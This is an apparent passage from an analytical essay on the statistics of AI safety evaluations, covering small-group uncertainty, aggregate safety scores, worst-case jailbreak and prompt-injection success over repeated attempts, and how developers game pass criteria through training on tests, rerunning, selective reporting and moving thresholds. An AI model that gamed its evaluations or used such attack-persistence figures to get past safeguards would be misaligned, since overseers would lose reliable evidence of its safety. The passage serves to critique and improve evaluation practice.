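The simplest alternative to suppression is to publish every group's count with a confidence interval. The impact ratio for the 41 Native American applicants would be 0.85, with a 95% interval from about 0.60 to 1.21, so the data are compatible with both a serious disparity and none. For Model B's Hindi prompts, the interval would reveal a problem hidden by suppression.

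*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) takes this approach with data from more than 250,000 hospital admissions. It looks for groups of patients for whom two prediction models disagree, especially where the outcomes are serious. One small group, defined by age and a heart diagnosis, had a high estimate, but it was too uncertain to make the group a high priority. The paper recommends reporting statistical power as well as uncertainty, so readers know what an audit could have missed.

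Readers of system cards would benefit from knowing how many prompts each group had. For example, the minimal differences between languages reported for Claude Mythos Preview are reassuring only if each language had enough prompts. If a model fails on 2% of prompts in one language, a test of 100 prompts in that language would find no failures about 13% of the time.

Reporting intervals has drawbacks. Some readers will ignore the interval and quote only the 0.85. A group that is always small may get an inconclusive result every year, which protects its members no better than omitting the result. Requiring proof for every group before a model can pass may also block good models, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' digit-recognition test. Intervals also don't resolve privacy concerns about very small groups, because those concerns come from publishing the group's count.

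### Testing the small group more

*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that random evaluation rarely detects harm to small groups. Most of a random sample comes from other groups. A developer can instead oversample a small group, giving it a larger share of the tests than it has of real use. AILuminate does something similar by using the same number of prompts in every language.

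If the developer in the invented example divided its 3,000 prompts equally, it would have 1,000 in Hindi. With the same 5% failure rate, the interval would narrow to about 3.7–6.5%. The English result would become less precise because it would be based on 1,000 prompts instead of 2,400.

The developer would also have to weight each language's failure rate by its share of the original test to get a valid overall rate. The weighted average is 0.6%, the same as Model B's overall rate. A simple average of the three languages' rates is 2.1%, more than three times as high.

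More prompts cost money, and good ones in a less common language may be hard to write. Translating the English prompts is cheaper but could miss how Hindi speakers phrase harmful requests.

Employers can't oversample in the same way, because they can't produce more Native Hawaiian applicants. New York allows auditors to use test data when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, but it sets no requirements for significance or test data. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that generated applicants' scores with a random number function and another in which every group had the same selection rate, neither of which would show how the tool treats real people.

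### Pooling and merging

An employer with ten Native American applicants a year would have 50 after five years. Pooling the years gives a more precise average, but if the vendor has updated the tool, the average may describe a version that nobody uses any more. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want audits to use only the last 12 months of data, from hiring relevant to New York City. This would make the results more current but the smallest groups even smaller, which conflicts somewhat with their proposal to report a ratio for every group.

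New York allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Suppose ten employers each have ten Native American applicants and select half of everyone else. Nine of the employers select five of their Native American applicants, and the tenth selects two. The pooled impact ratio is 0.94, although the ratio at the tenth employer is 0.4. With so few applicants, the 0.4 could be due to chance, but nobody reading the pooled audit would have a reason to look into it. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that had posted it.

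Merging groups has a similar drawback. If the developer combined Spanish and Hindi, Model B would have 9 failures in 600 prompts, or 1.5%, with an interval of about 0.7% to 2.8%. That rate is still above the target, so readers would know that something was wrong outside English. But they wouldn't know that the Hindi failure rate was more than six times the Spanish one, and a Spanish speaker might avoid the model for no good reason.

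Merging does less damage when groups have similar results. In the city's first example, the tool selected 44% of Native American applicants and 44% of Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants. Combining them gives a group of 160 and narrows the interval for the impact ratio to about 0.70 to 1.02. But a tester can't know that two groups are similar if it has too little data on each, and people in a merged category may object that the groups share only their small size. The strongest reason to merge is privacy, because individuals are harder to identify in a larger group and their results stay in the published figures.

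### Borrowing information from other groups

Statisticians who estimate poverty or illness in small districts face the same problem, and they often use models that borrow information from larger areas. The simplest version, known as shrinkage, moves each group's rate toward the overall average:

estimate = average + w × (group's rate − average)

The weight, w, is the true variance between groups divided by the sum of that variance and the group's sampling variance. A large group has little sampling variance, so its weight is close to 1 and its estimate barely moves. In the example with five groups of 25, the weight is about 0.0020 ÷ 0.0120, or one-sixth. The lowest group's estimate rises from 40% to 50%, and the highest group's falls from 68% to about 55%. The ratio of the lowest estimate to the highest rises from 0.59 to 0.91.

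Across many groups, these estimates will usually be closer to the truth than the raw rates, but they can be badly wrong for a group that differs from the rest. With a weight of one-sixth, Model B's estimated failure rate in Hindi would be 1.3% instead of 5.0%. A well-fitted model would give Hindi a higher weight because the languages differ so much, but with only three languages it would have little data for estimating that variation. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* lists borrowing from compatible sources "without erasing rare groups" as an open problem.

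*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) applies methods from small-district statistics to AI tests. It notes that model-based estimates often have less random variation but some bias, so testers have to judge them by their total error. It recommends choosing the amount of smoothing with a form of cross-validation, in which testers check estimates against data they have set aside. This can show whether smoothing helps across all groups, but it is less informative about the smallest ones because they have so little data to set aside.

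A developer that uses shrinkage should therefore publish the raw counts beside the smoothed estimates and be reluctant to pass a group on the smoothed estimate alone. Suppose a model fails on 2 of 100 prompts in one language, and its average failure rate across languages is 0.2%. If that language's own result gets a weight of one-sixth, the smoothed estimate is 0.5%, which depends mostly on results from other languages. Testing another 500 prompts in that language would give a better basis for the decision.

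## Combining results into one safety score

A developer may have a separate failure rate for each language or type of harm, but it makes a single decision about whether to release the model. Developers and benchmarks therefore often combine the rates into an aggregate score, one figure or grade for the whole test. Whether a model passes can depend on how they combine the rates.

### Five ways to combine results

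| Method | Calculation | Model B's result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate | Divide all failures by all prompts | 0.6% |
| Equal weights | Average the three languages' failure rates | 2.1% |
| Severity weights | Count serious failures more heavily | Depends on the weights |
| Worst category | Take the highest failure rate | 5.0% |
| Pass every category | Apply the limit to each language separately | Fails in Spanish and Hindi at 0.5% |

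Model B misses the 0.5% target by every method. If the target were 1%, it would pass only by the pooled rate. If the target were 3%, it would also pass by the equal-weight average, but its worst category would still fail.

The choice of method can also change which of two models looks safer. Suppose Model C fails on 1.0% of the prompts in each language. Its pooled rate, average and worst-category rate are all 1.0%, so Model B looks safer than Model C on the pooled rate but less safe on the other two measures.

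The pooled rate is the best estimate of how often users will receive harmful responses if the mix of test prompts matches the mix of real requests. Equal weights make sense if the developer considers all languages equally important, however many people use them. The failure rate in the worst category indicates the risk to the users who face the most, but chance tends to inflate it. If a model truly failed 0.5% of the time in each of twelve categories, its worst observed rate would average about 1.9% with 100 prompts per category and 0.9% with 1,000.

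Omitting a small group can change the pooled rate much less than the equal-weight average or the worst-category rate. Without the Hindi result, Model B's pooled rate would fall from 0.6% to 0.45%, its equal-weight average from 2.1% to 0.6%, and its worst-category rate from 5.0% to 0.8%.

A test in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra shows a similar reversal in real results. It measures how often models cause unintended harm in simulated workplaces, such as making a purchase that nobody approved. These are the results without the confirmation policy, which tells a model when to ask the user first:

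| Measure | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | 19.7% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Average of seven categories | 10.7% | 11.0% | 1.8% |
| Worst category (unauthorized transactions) | 33.5% | 38.0% | 6.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has a lower overall rate than GPT-5.6 Luna but does worse on the other two measures. The gaps are small and may be due to chance. Astra does better than both on all three measures. But its overall rate of 3.4% combines four categories with no bad outcomes and one with a rate of 6.8%, which would matter to a company that plans to let the model spend money.

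### Weighting failures by severity

AILuminate labels each response as either a violation or not, so a response that gives financial advice without a disclaimer lowers the overall grade as much as one that helps a user make nerve gas. *AILuminate* lists a graded scale as a possible improvement.

Severity weights address this problem but require someone to decide how much worse one harm is than another. Suppose 3 of Model B's 18 failures are severe, compared with 1 of Model A's 30. If a severe failure counts as 5 ordinary ones, Model B scores 30 and Model A scores 34, so Model B ranks as safer. The ranking reverses at any weight above 7. At a weight of 10, for example, Model B scores 45 and Model A scores 39.

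Large weights on severe failures also make the score less reliable, because it then depends mostly on the rarest failures. The difference between three severe failures and one could easily be due to chance.

Counting all flags at or above a severity cutoff is simpler than weighting them by severity. OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks and reported that Astra received about 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI didn't have to decide how many flags at severity 3 equal one at severity 4, but a flag at either level counts the same in this figure.

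### Requiring a pass in every category

A rule that requires a pass in every category prevents good results in one area from hiding bad results in another. Its cost is a high rate of false fails. With 1,000 prompts in a category, a limit of 0.5% allows at most 4 failures, and a model with a true failure rate of 0.2% would pass about 95% of the time. If it has a 95% chance in each of twelve independent categories, its chance of passing all of them is:

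0.95¹² ≈ 0.54, or 54%

Although this model is safe enough to pass every category, it would fail under the rule 46% of the time. It would almost always pass if the developer applied the same limit to the pooled failure rate across all 12,000 prompts. To have a 95% chance of passing all twelve categories, a model would need a true failure rate of about 0.1% in each, a fifth of the limit.

The developer could compensate by allowing 6 failures per category instead of 4. The model with a true failure rate of 0.2% would then pass all twelve categories about 95% of the time, but dangerous models would also pass more often. A model with a true failure rate of 1% in one category, twice the limit, would pass that category 13% of the time instead of 3%.

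### Corrections for many tests

Comparisons with a predecessor have the same problem. If a developer checks twelve categories for a regression at the 0.05 significance level and nothing has changed, it will get at least one false alarm about 46% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a category counts as a regression only if its p-value is below about 0.004. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%.

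The correction makes real regressions harder to detect. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a regression in one category would have about a 47% chance after correcting for twelve categories. If a developer blocks a release only when it finds evidence of harm, the correction makes it easier to release a harmful model, as in the simulations by Zhang and colleagues. Benjamini and Hochberg's less strict method, published in 1995, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged categories. It misses fewer regressions but allows more false alarms.

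The developer needs no correction if it requires strong evidence of safety in every category. A model that is unsafe in one category has to pass that category's test, so its chance of a false pass stays at or below 5%. The developer does need a correction if it publishes an upper bound for each category and wants to be 95% confident that all twelve are right. To show rates below 0.5%, it would then need 1,094 clean prompts per category instead of 598.

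### AILuminate's overall and hazard grades

AILuminate publishes a grade for each of its twelve hazards and an overall grade. Each hazard grade uses only the 1,000 prompts written for that hazard, while the overall grade pools all 12,000 responses. Both use the five bands described earlier. Because every hazard has the same number of prompts, pooling weights the hazards equally. Ordinary users don't ask about weapons and financial advice equally often, so the overall violation rate doesn't estimate how often they see violations.

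The overall grade can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the reference fails on 15 of the 1,000 prompts for each of twelve hazards. A model that fails on 2 prompts for each of eleven hazards and on 60 for the twelfth has 82 failures, compared with 180 for the reference. Its overall ratio is 0.46, so its overall grade is Very Good, but its ratio for the twelfth hazard is 4, and its grade there is Poor.

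Hazard grades can be inaccurate because AILuminate assigns each violation to the hazard that the prompt was meant to test, even if the response involves a different one. If a prompt about defamation produced a response that helps with fraud, the violation would lower the defamation grade instead of the fraud grade. This doesn't affect the overall failure rate, which counts violations of any kind.

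Some hazards matter only in certain products. Sexual content might be acceptable in an app for adults but not in one for children. A company choosing a model may want to ignore hazards that don't apply to its product, which it can do only if it has separate results for each hazard.

### Average and worst-case scores

An average score counts each attempt separately, whereas a worst-case score counts a success only if the model withstands every attempt. OpenAI uses a worst-case score in a test where attackers adapt to Astra's answers over several turns, so Astra succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attempts allowed.

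If a model is safe in 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of being safe in every one of 100 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Safe responses per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | Under 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

By the same arithmetic, a model with a high average refusal rate can still be likely to comply at least once over repeated attempts. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent and these rates held, an attacker would have a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries against Astra and in two against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other safeguards, such as classifiers, would make a real attack harder.

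Attempts are rarely independent, so an average can't simply be converted into a worst-case score. Suppose two models are both safe in 99% of attempts. The first has a 1% chance of failing on any request, while the second always fails on the same 1% of requests and never on the rest. After 100 attempts at each request, the first model would be safe in every attempt on about 37% of requests, and the second on 99%.

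Attackers can also learn from their failures. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of revision. Assuming an 8% chance on every attempt would have greatly understated the danger.

OpenAI's results for prompt injection, in which outside material contains instructions meant to hijack an agent, show how much the two kinds of score can differ. In OpenAI's own automated test, Astra resisted an average of 99.79% of indirect attacks. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded at least once in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios. The two figures are compatible because the attacks were different and only the Gray Swan figure accounts for repeated attempts. Publishing only the 99.79% would give readers little idea of the risk from a persistent attacker.

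An average score is useful for estimating harm in everyday use, but a worst-case score is better for assessing the risk from persistent attackers, who can keep trying until one attempt works. A worst-case score means little unless the developer states the number of attempts, because any model with some chance of failing will eventually fail if it is tested enough times.

The same issue arises within a conversation. For simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that follow its policies. If each message independently had a 99% chance of following them, only about 82% of conversations with 20 model messages would have no violations.

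### Would a retest give the same grade?

An aggregate score is useful only if it is reasonably stable. In the invented example, Model B earned a grade of Very Good on AILuminate's scale. If the measured rates were exactly right and the developer repeated both tests with 3,000 new prompts, Model B would drop to Good about 20% of the time, compared with about 5% with 12,000 prompts.

Those figures cover only the choice of prompts. *AILuminate* identifies grader error as the largest source of uncertainty and warns that a result's error band can span several grades. A one-grade difference between two chatbots may therefore mean very little.

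Changing how testers present the questions can affect results more than chance does. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large study. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation averaged 0.74 on ten benchmarks but 0.25 on four where answer format mattered, probably because HELM gave the models worked examples and Desai and colleagues did not. These averages are rough because only three models appeared in both studies.

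### Do safety benchmarks agree with one another?

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks on whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. Tests of the same quality should give similar results (convergent validity) and should be distinguishable from tests of other qualities (discriminant validity). Developers often skip such checks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a review in which only 53.4% of the benchmarks examined came with any evidence of this kind.

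Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks with the same label usually ranked models similarly, but safety benchmarks often did not. Among tests of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many correlations were close to zero or negative. A benchmark's scoring method predicted agreement between rankings better than the subject it claimed to measure did. Rankings for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark were more alike than rankings for gender bias on different benchmarks.

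Weak agreement doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues point out that safety may consist of several distinct qualities, which need not rise and fall together. For example, models that refused more harmful requests tended to accept fewer harmless ones. Averaging these two rates can be uninformative. A model that refuses everything would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, a model that refuses nothing would score the reverse, and both would average 50%.

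Safety benchmarks for AI agents also rank models differently. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested 12 models on four benchmarks. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so the benchmark rankings agreed no better than chance.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B ranked first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It ranked second to last at resisting injected instructions and last at recognizing that records of safe agent behavior were safe. A company could call this model the safest or one of the least safe, depending on which benchmark it chose.

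Comparing only a few models can also suggest patterns that aren't there. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm scores and recognizing safe behavior across seven models, but the correlation went from −0.64 to 0.02 when they compared 18. They ran each model only once per benchmark, so they couldn't tell how much the scores would vary on a retest.

They found a different problem in the main score for R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell safe records from unsafe ones. The score, F1, combines two quantities: the share of unsafe records that the model flags, and the share of flagged records that are truly unsafe. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that flagged every record would score:

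F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69

This is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, although the program can't tell safe records from unsafe ones. Averaging its accuracy on safe records with its accuracy on unsafe records would have given it 0.5, the same as guessing.

### Safety or general capability?

A safety score may rise simply because a model has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks into one score and calculated how that score correlated with results on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

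In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models got better safety scores.

| Safety benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | More resistance to attacks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
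| WMDP, biology | Less knowledge that could help make weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report how strongly their scores correlate with capability. This is good advice, but an improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is safer in that respect even if the only cause is a larger training run. The correlation matters more when a developer credits the improvement to safety work or uses the score as evidence about a different kind of risk.

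Averaging can hide a worse result on one benchmark. If a new model gained 10 safety points on TruthfulQA but lost 10 on WMDP because it knew more about dangerous biology, its average safety score would stay the same.

Later work has found similar problems in newer models. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, the bias test in Anthropic's system cards, was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests. One BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct response is that the question can't be answered. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly, and the accuracy score doesn't show which. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers report accuracy more often.

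Llama 3.1 8B may have come first on AgentHarm for a related reason. An agent gets credit on this benchmark for every step of a harmful task that it doesn't complete, whether it refused or was unable to do it. Wang and colleagues did find some evidence that AgentHarm measures more than general ability. After they adjusted for performance on two knowledge tests, AgentHarm scores still correlated with resistance to jailbreaks at 0.72, though the interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is weak evidence about other kinds of safety.

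A single score is easier to defend for capability than for safety. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' results on ten capability benchmarks, so a model's score on one benchmark is a good predictor of its scores on the others. There is no similar evidence in the safety studies that a model's score on one safety test predicts its scores on others.

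### The case for a single score

Anyone deciding whether to release, buy or permit a model has to combine the results, with or without a written formula. *AILuminate* provides its overall grade for nontechnical people facing such yes-or-no choices. A buyer comparing ten chatbots, each with twelve hazard grades, would have 120 grades to consider and would probably settle on some informal average.

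A single score also makes it harder for a developer to report only its favorable results. A company with 40 results can advertise the five that improved, but if it has committed to an overall score, it must explain any decline. Public grades put some pressure on companies that would rather avoid them. On one of its results pages, MLCommons names models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA whose providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit their results.

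A combined score has these advantages only if the developer fixes the formula before testing and publishes it with the category results, so that others can try different weights. The developer can also combine an overall limit with a looser cap on each category, such as a pooled failure rate below 0.5% and no more than 2% in any category, with stricter caps for the gravest harms. With 1,000 prompts per category, a model with a true failure rate of 0.2% in every category would almost never exceed the 2% cap, whereas a model with a true failure rate of 6% in one category would almost always exceed it, however well it did on the other eleven.

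## How pass criteria are gamed and how to prevent it

A developer can often get under a limit without making the system any safer. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. This can happen without anyone cheating. A team that reruns a test after fixing a bug, or drops a benchmark that it finds uninformative, may have a good reason each time and still end up with an unjustified pass.

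### Training on the test

Suppose a model fails on 1.0% of harmful requests, and its developer then trains it to refuse half of the 3,000 test prompts. The expected number of failures falls from 30 to 15. If the pass criterion is 14 or fewer failures, the model's chance of passing rises from about 0.1% to 47%, although it is no safer on other requests.

A tester can detect whether a model has memorized a test's prompts by writing new prompts of the same kind and checking whether the model does worse on them. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new school arithmetic problems to match those in GSM8K, a public benchmark. Some models were up to 8 percentage points less accurate on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops in accuracy, which suggests that they had memorized some of it. The most advanced models showed little sign of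 this.

Developers can gain a similar advantage without the test questions themselves by training on enough questions like them. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%.

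Safety training makes it harder to distinguish gaming from legitimate improvement, because developers ought to train their models to resist any successful jailbreak they discover. OpenAI checks that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. Passing this check shows that the company has fixed known problems, but not that a new attack would fail. Developers should therefore report results on known attacks separately from results on attacks they haven't used in training.

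### Rerunning until the model passes

If Model B's true failure rate is 0.6%, it has about a 21% chance of passing a test that allows at most 14 failures in 3,000 prompts. If the developer runs the test five times, with new prompts each time, the model has about a 69% chance of passing at least once. If the developer instead had to combine all five results and keep the total failure rate below 0.5%, the chance of passing would be about 5%.

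A score just inside the limit is suspicious when the developer doesn't say how many times it ran the test. The same applies when a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score. On Chatbot Arena, some providers could test several versions privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta there in one month before the release of Llama 4.

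Picking the best score exaggerates quality even if every version is equally good. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points above its true level on average.

Arena, the leaderboard's operator, disputes the study. It says any provider may submit as many versions as capacity allows, and that larger companies naturally submit more. Singh and colleagues had also reported different scores for identical copies of a model, such as 1069 and 1054. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the differences were within the expected noise. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about selection, because a provider that publishes the best of many scores benefits from noise.

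According to The Decoder, the operators also called private testing a legitimate way to find the version that users like best. This is a better defense, because users benefit if the versions really differ and the company releases the one that won. New votes after the release would also remove the bias from a lucky early score. But Singh and colleagues point out that there was no guarantee customers could use the version on the leaderboard.

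Several Cohere employees helped write the study. Cohere competes on the leaderboard and had complained to its operators about how often its models appeared. Votes for the better answer also don't measure safety. The case is still relevant because safety tests create the same temptation to publish the best of many scores.

In capability tests, developers have an incentive to get low scores, because low scores are reassuring. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training and bases its decision on both the release candidates and trends during training. A cautious rule would use the highest score from any version unless the developer could explain why the released model was less capable.

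### Publishing only the favorable tests

A developer that runs 20 independent tests on two equally safe models, each at a one-sided 0.05 threshold, has about a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant improvement. It could publish that result and leave out the rest without stating anything false.

The best evidence of selective publication is a test that appears in one system card and is missing from the next. But a developer can have a good reason to drop a test. OpenAI dropped two prompt injection tests from its Astra card because recent models had saturated them, and it named both tests. A saturated test can still reveal a regression, so a developer that stops publishing the scores could keep running the test and report any decline.

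Developers can also change results after publication. OpenAI's change log for the Astra card records that the company corrected its scores on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, because it had configured the test wrongly. The log also records that OpenAI removed a chart comparing how often models reason about being graded or monitored, which it said was to reduce confusion. Readers of the current card can't judge whether the chart was confusing or unfavorable. Keeping the old version available would solve this.

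### Choosing a convenient comparator

In a harm test, a new model looks good when compared with one that fails often. In a capability test, a convenient comparison is with a very capable model, which makes the new one appear to add little risk.

For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran only automated tests of biological and chemical risk. It skipped expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and trials with human participants. It reasoned that Opus 4.8 was less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had already judged to be below the CB-2 threshold. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that this reasoning holds only if Opus 4.8 is no more capable than Mythos Preview in every relevant respect, and that Opus 4.8 did better on two of the tests. On one of them, predicting the properties of RNA sequences,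 Opus 4.8 scored 0.786 and Mythos Preview 0.768.

That gap is small, and Mythos Preview was ahead on most of the other measures, so Anthropic's conclusion was probably right. But Anthropic had not made Mythos Preview generally available. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz warns of a pattern in which a company holds back one model as too dangerous, then cites that model to argue that the next one needs no extra precautions. He doesn't think this happened with Opus 4.8.

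A comparator deserves scrutiny if it changes from one release to the next without explanation, or if it isn't the system people would otherwise use.

### Redrawing the groups

A developer can lower its overall failure rate by leaving out a group that did badly, such as Model B's Hindi prompts, or hide that group's result by merging the group with another. New York City's 2% rule also lets auditors omit small groups. A change to the minimum group size or the categories is most suspicious when it removes a group that did badly in the previous report.

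AI developers don't yet have a long record of responding to such rules, but schools in the United States do. The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in 2002, combined three kinds of rule discussed earlier. States set fixed targets for the share of pupils who were proficient in reading and math. Schools had to meet the targets overall and for separate groups, such as Black pupils or pupils from poor families. A group that missed its target could still pass under an improvement rule if the share of its pupils below proficiency fell by at least a tenth in a year and the group met another condition. Each state also chose a minimum group size, below which a group's results didn't count separately.

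In 2006 the Associated Press estimated from 2003–04 enrollment data that these minimums kept about 1.9 million pupils' scores, or about one in 14, from being counted in schools' results for racial groups. Minority pupils were about seven times as likely as white pupils to be left out. In the previous two years, nearly two dozen states had obtained federal approval to change their minimums or similar rules.

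The excluded scores still counted toward schools' overall results, as the Hindi prompts would if Model B's developer withheld only the separate figure. But a school faced less pressure to help a group whose results didn't count on their own. Larger minimums also reduce errors due to chance, so the figures don't show that states raised their minimums to protect schools.

A group could also pass the improvement rule by chance. Suppose 24 of a group's 40 pupils scored below proficiency one year, and the group needed 21 or fewer the next. If each pupil still had a 60% chance of scoring below proficiency, the group would pass about one time in five.

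### Pupils near the pass mark

In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach tested whether fixed proficiency targets led Chicago schools to concentrate on pupils near the pass mark. They compared fifth graders who took the state test in 2002, after the federal law took effect, with fifth graders who took it in 2001, when less depended on the results. They used third-grade scores to compare pupils who had started at similar levels. They also studied a similar reform the city introduced in 1996.

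After both reforms, reading and math scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the distribution. Scores did not improve for roughly the bottom fifth of pupils, and the evidence for the highest-scoring pupils was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach concluded that teachers had shifted attention toward pupils close to the standard. Under the target, a school gained nothing by raising a very low score only slightly.

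Pass marks don't always have the effects seen in Chicago. In a 2008 study of another state's schools, Matthew Springer found that pupils below proficiency made larger gains in schools that faced sanctions, and that these gains did not come at the expense of high-performing pupils.

A rule that counts how many languages pass could have the same effect on Model B. To get below 0.5%, the developer would have to eliminate two of the four Spanish failures but all five Hindi failures. It could therefore add a passing language more easily by working on Spanish, even though Hindi speakers face the higher failure rate. A rule that also rewarded improvement in languages far from the threshold would reduce this incentive.

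The comparison with schools has limits. A teacher who spends an hour with one pupil can't spend it with another, while a change in training can improve a model's answers in every language at once. Governments also set the rules for schools, whereas AI developers write most of their own criteria and can more easily change an inconvenient one. The school evidence supports the view that thresholds redirect effort, but it can't show how large the effect is in AI testing.

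### Anthropic's change to CB-2

Changing a threshold when a model is close to it is the hardest kind of gaming to identify, because developers sometimes have good reasons to rewrite a rule. Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on May 26, 2026, two days before it published the system card for Opus 4.8. The card sets out both versions, which differ in three respects:

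| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| What the model does | Significantly helps them make or obtain weapons and use them | Replaces one of the few leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Potential harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

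In its change log, Anthropic says the new version "revises" the threshold to "better track the threat model of concern." In the card, it instead calls the change a "clarification" of what it had meant. It adds that its past arguments that models were below the old threshold would also show that they were below the new one.

Mowshowitz accepts calling the change a "revision" but not a "clarification." He argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and therefore weakens the policy. He thinks a lack of leading specialists is only one of many barriers to a novel weapon, and that a well-funded state program might succeed with less distinguished virologists. He also doubts that a model must help with the whole process to be dangerous. He can see why someone might take Anthropic's position, but he objects to both its substance and how the company described it.

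He is right about the description, since changing the people, the kind of help and the scale of harm does more than clarify the rule. But the new threshold isn't strictly harder to reach. A model that replaced a leading specialist in developing a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would meet the new definition but not the old one, which required far greater harm. A model that greatly helped experts without replacing any of them could meet only the old definition.

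Anthropic's assurance about its past arguments covers only the models it had already judged. The change in the threshold's wording probably made no difference for Opus 4.8. Anthropic had judged the more capable Mythos Preview under the old wording, and as Mowshowitz understands it, Opus 4.8 doesn't cross the old threshold either. But *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* is correct that not crossing the new threshold doesn't by itself show that a model didn't cross the old one.

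The wording mattered more in June, when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5. The company concluded that the model fell short of the new threshold, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams' work on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success." That sounds a lot like the "significant" help in the old definition, so whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold may depend on whether the weapons could do far more harm than COVID-19. If Anthropic had reported a verdict under both wordings, readers would know whether the revision changed the outcome.

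The revision doesn't appear to have led to weaker safeguards. Anthropic released the public version, Fable 5, with new classifiers that restrict advanced biology research, even though it judged that the model hadn't crossed CB-2. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz writes that the model has probably crossed the "real CB-2," meaning the danger that motivated the threshold. He considers Anthropic's safeguard decisions good so far, but argues that a threshold should bind a company to act even when it would rather not. If the company adds safeguards below the threshold whenever it thinks best, outsiders have to trust its judgment.

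*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, another LessWrong post, proposes a remedy in which developers keep their highest thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. This would give developers a written reason for safeguards like those on Fable 5, but it would also give them more thresholds that they could move.

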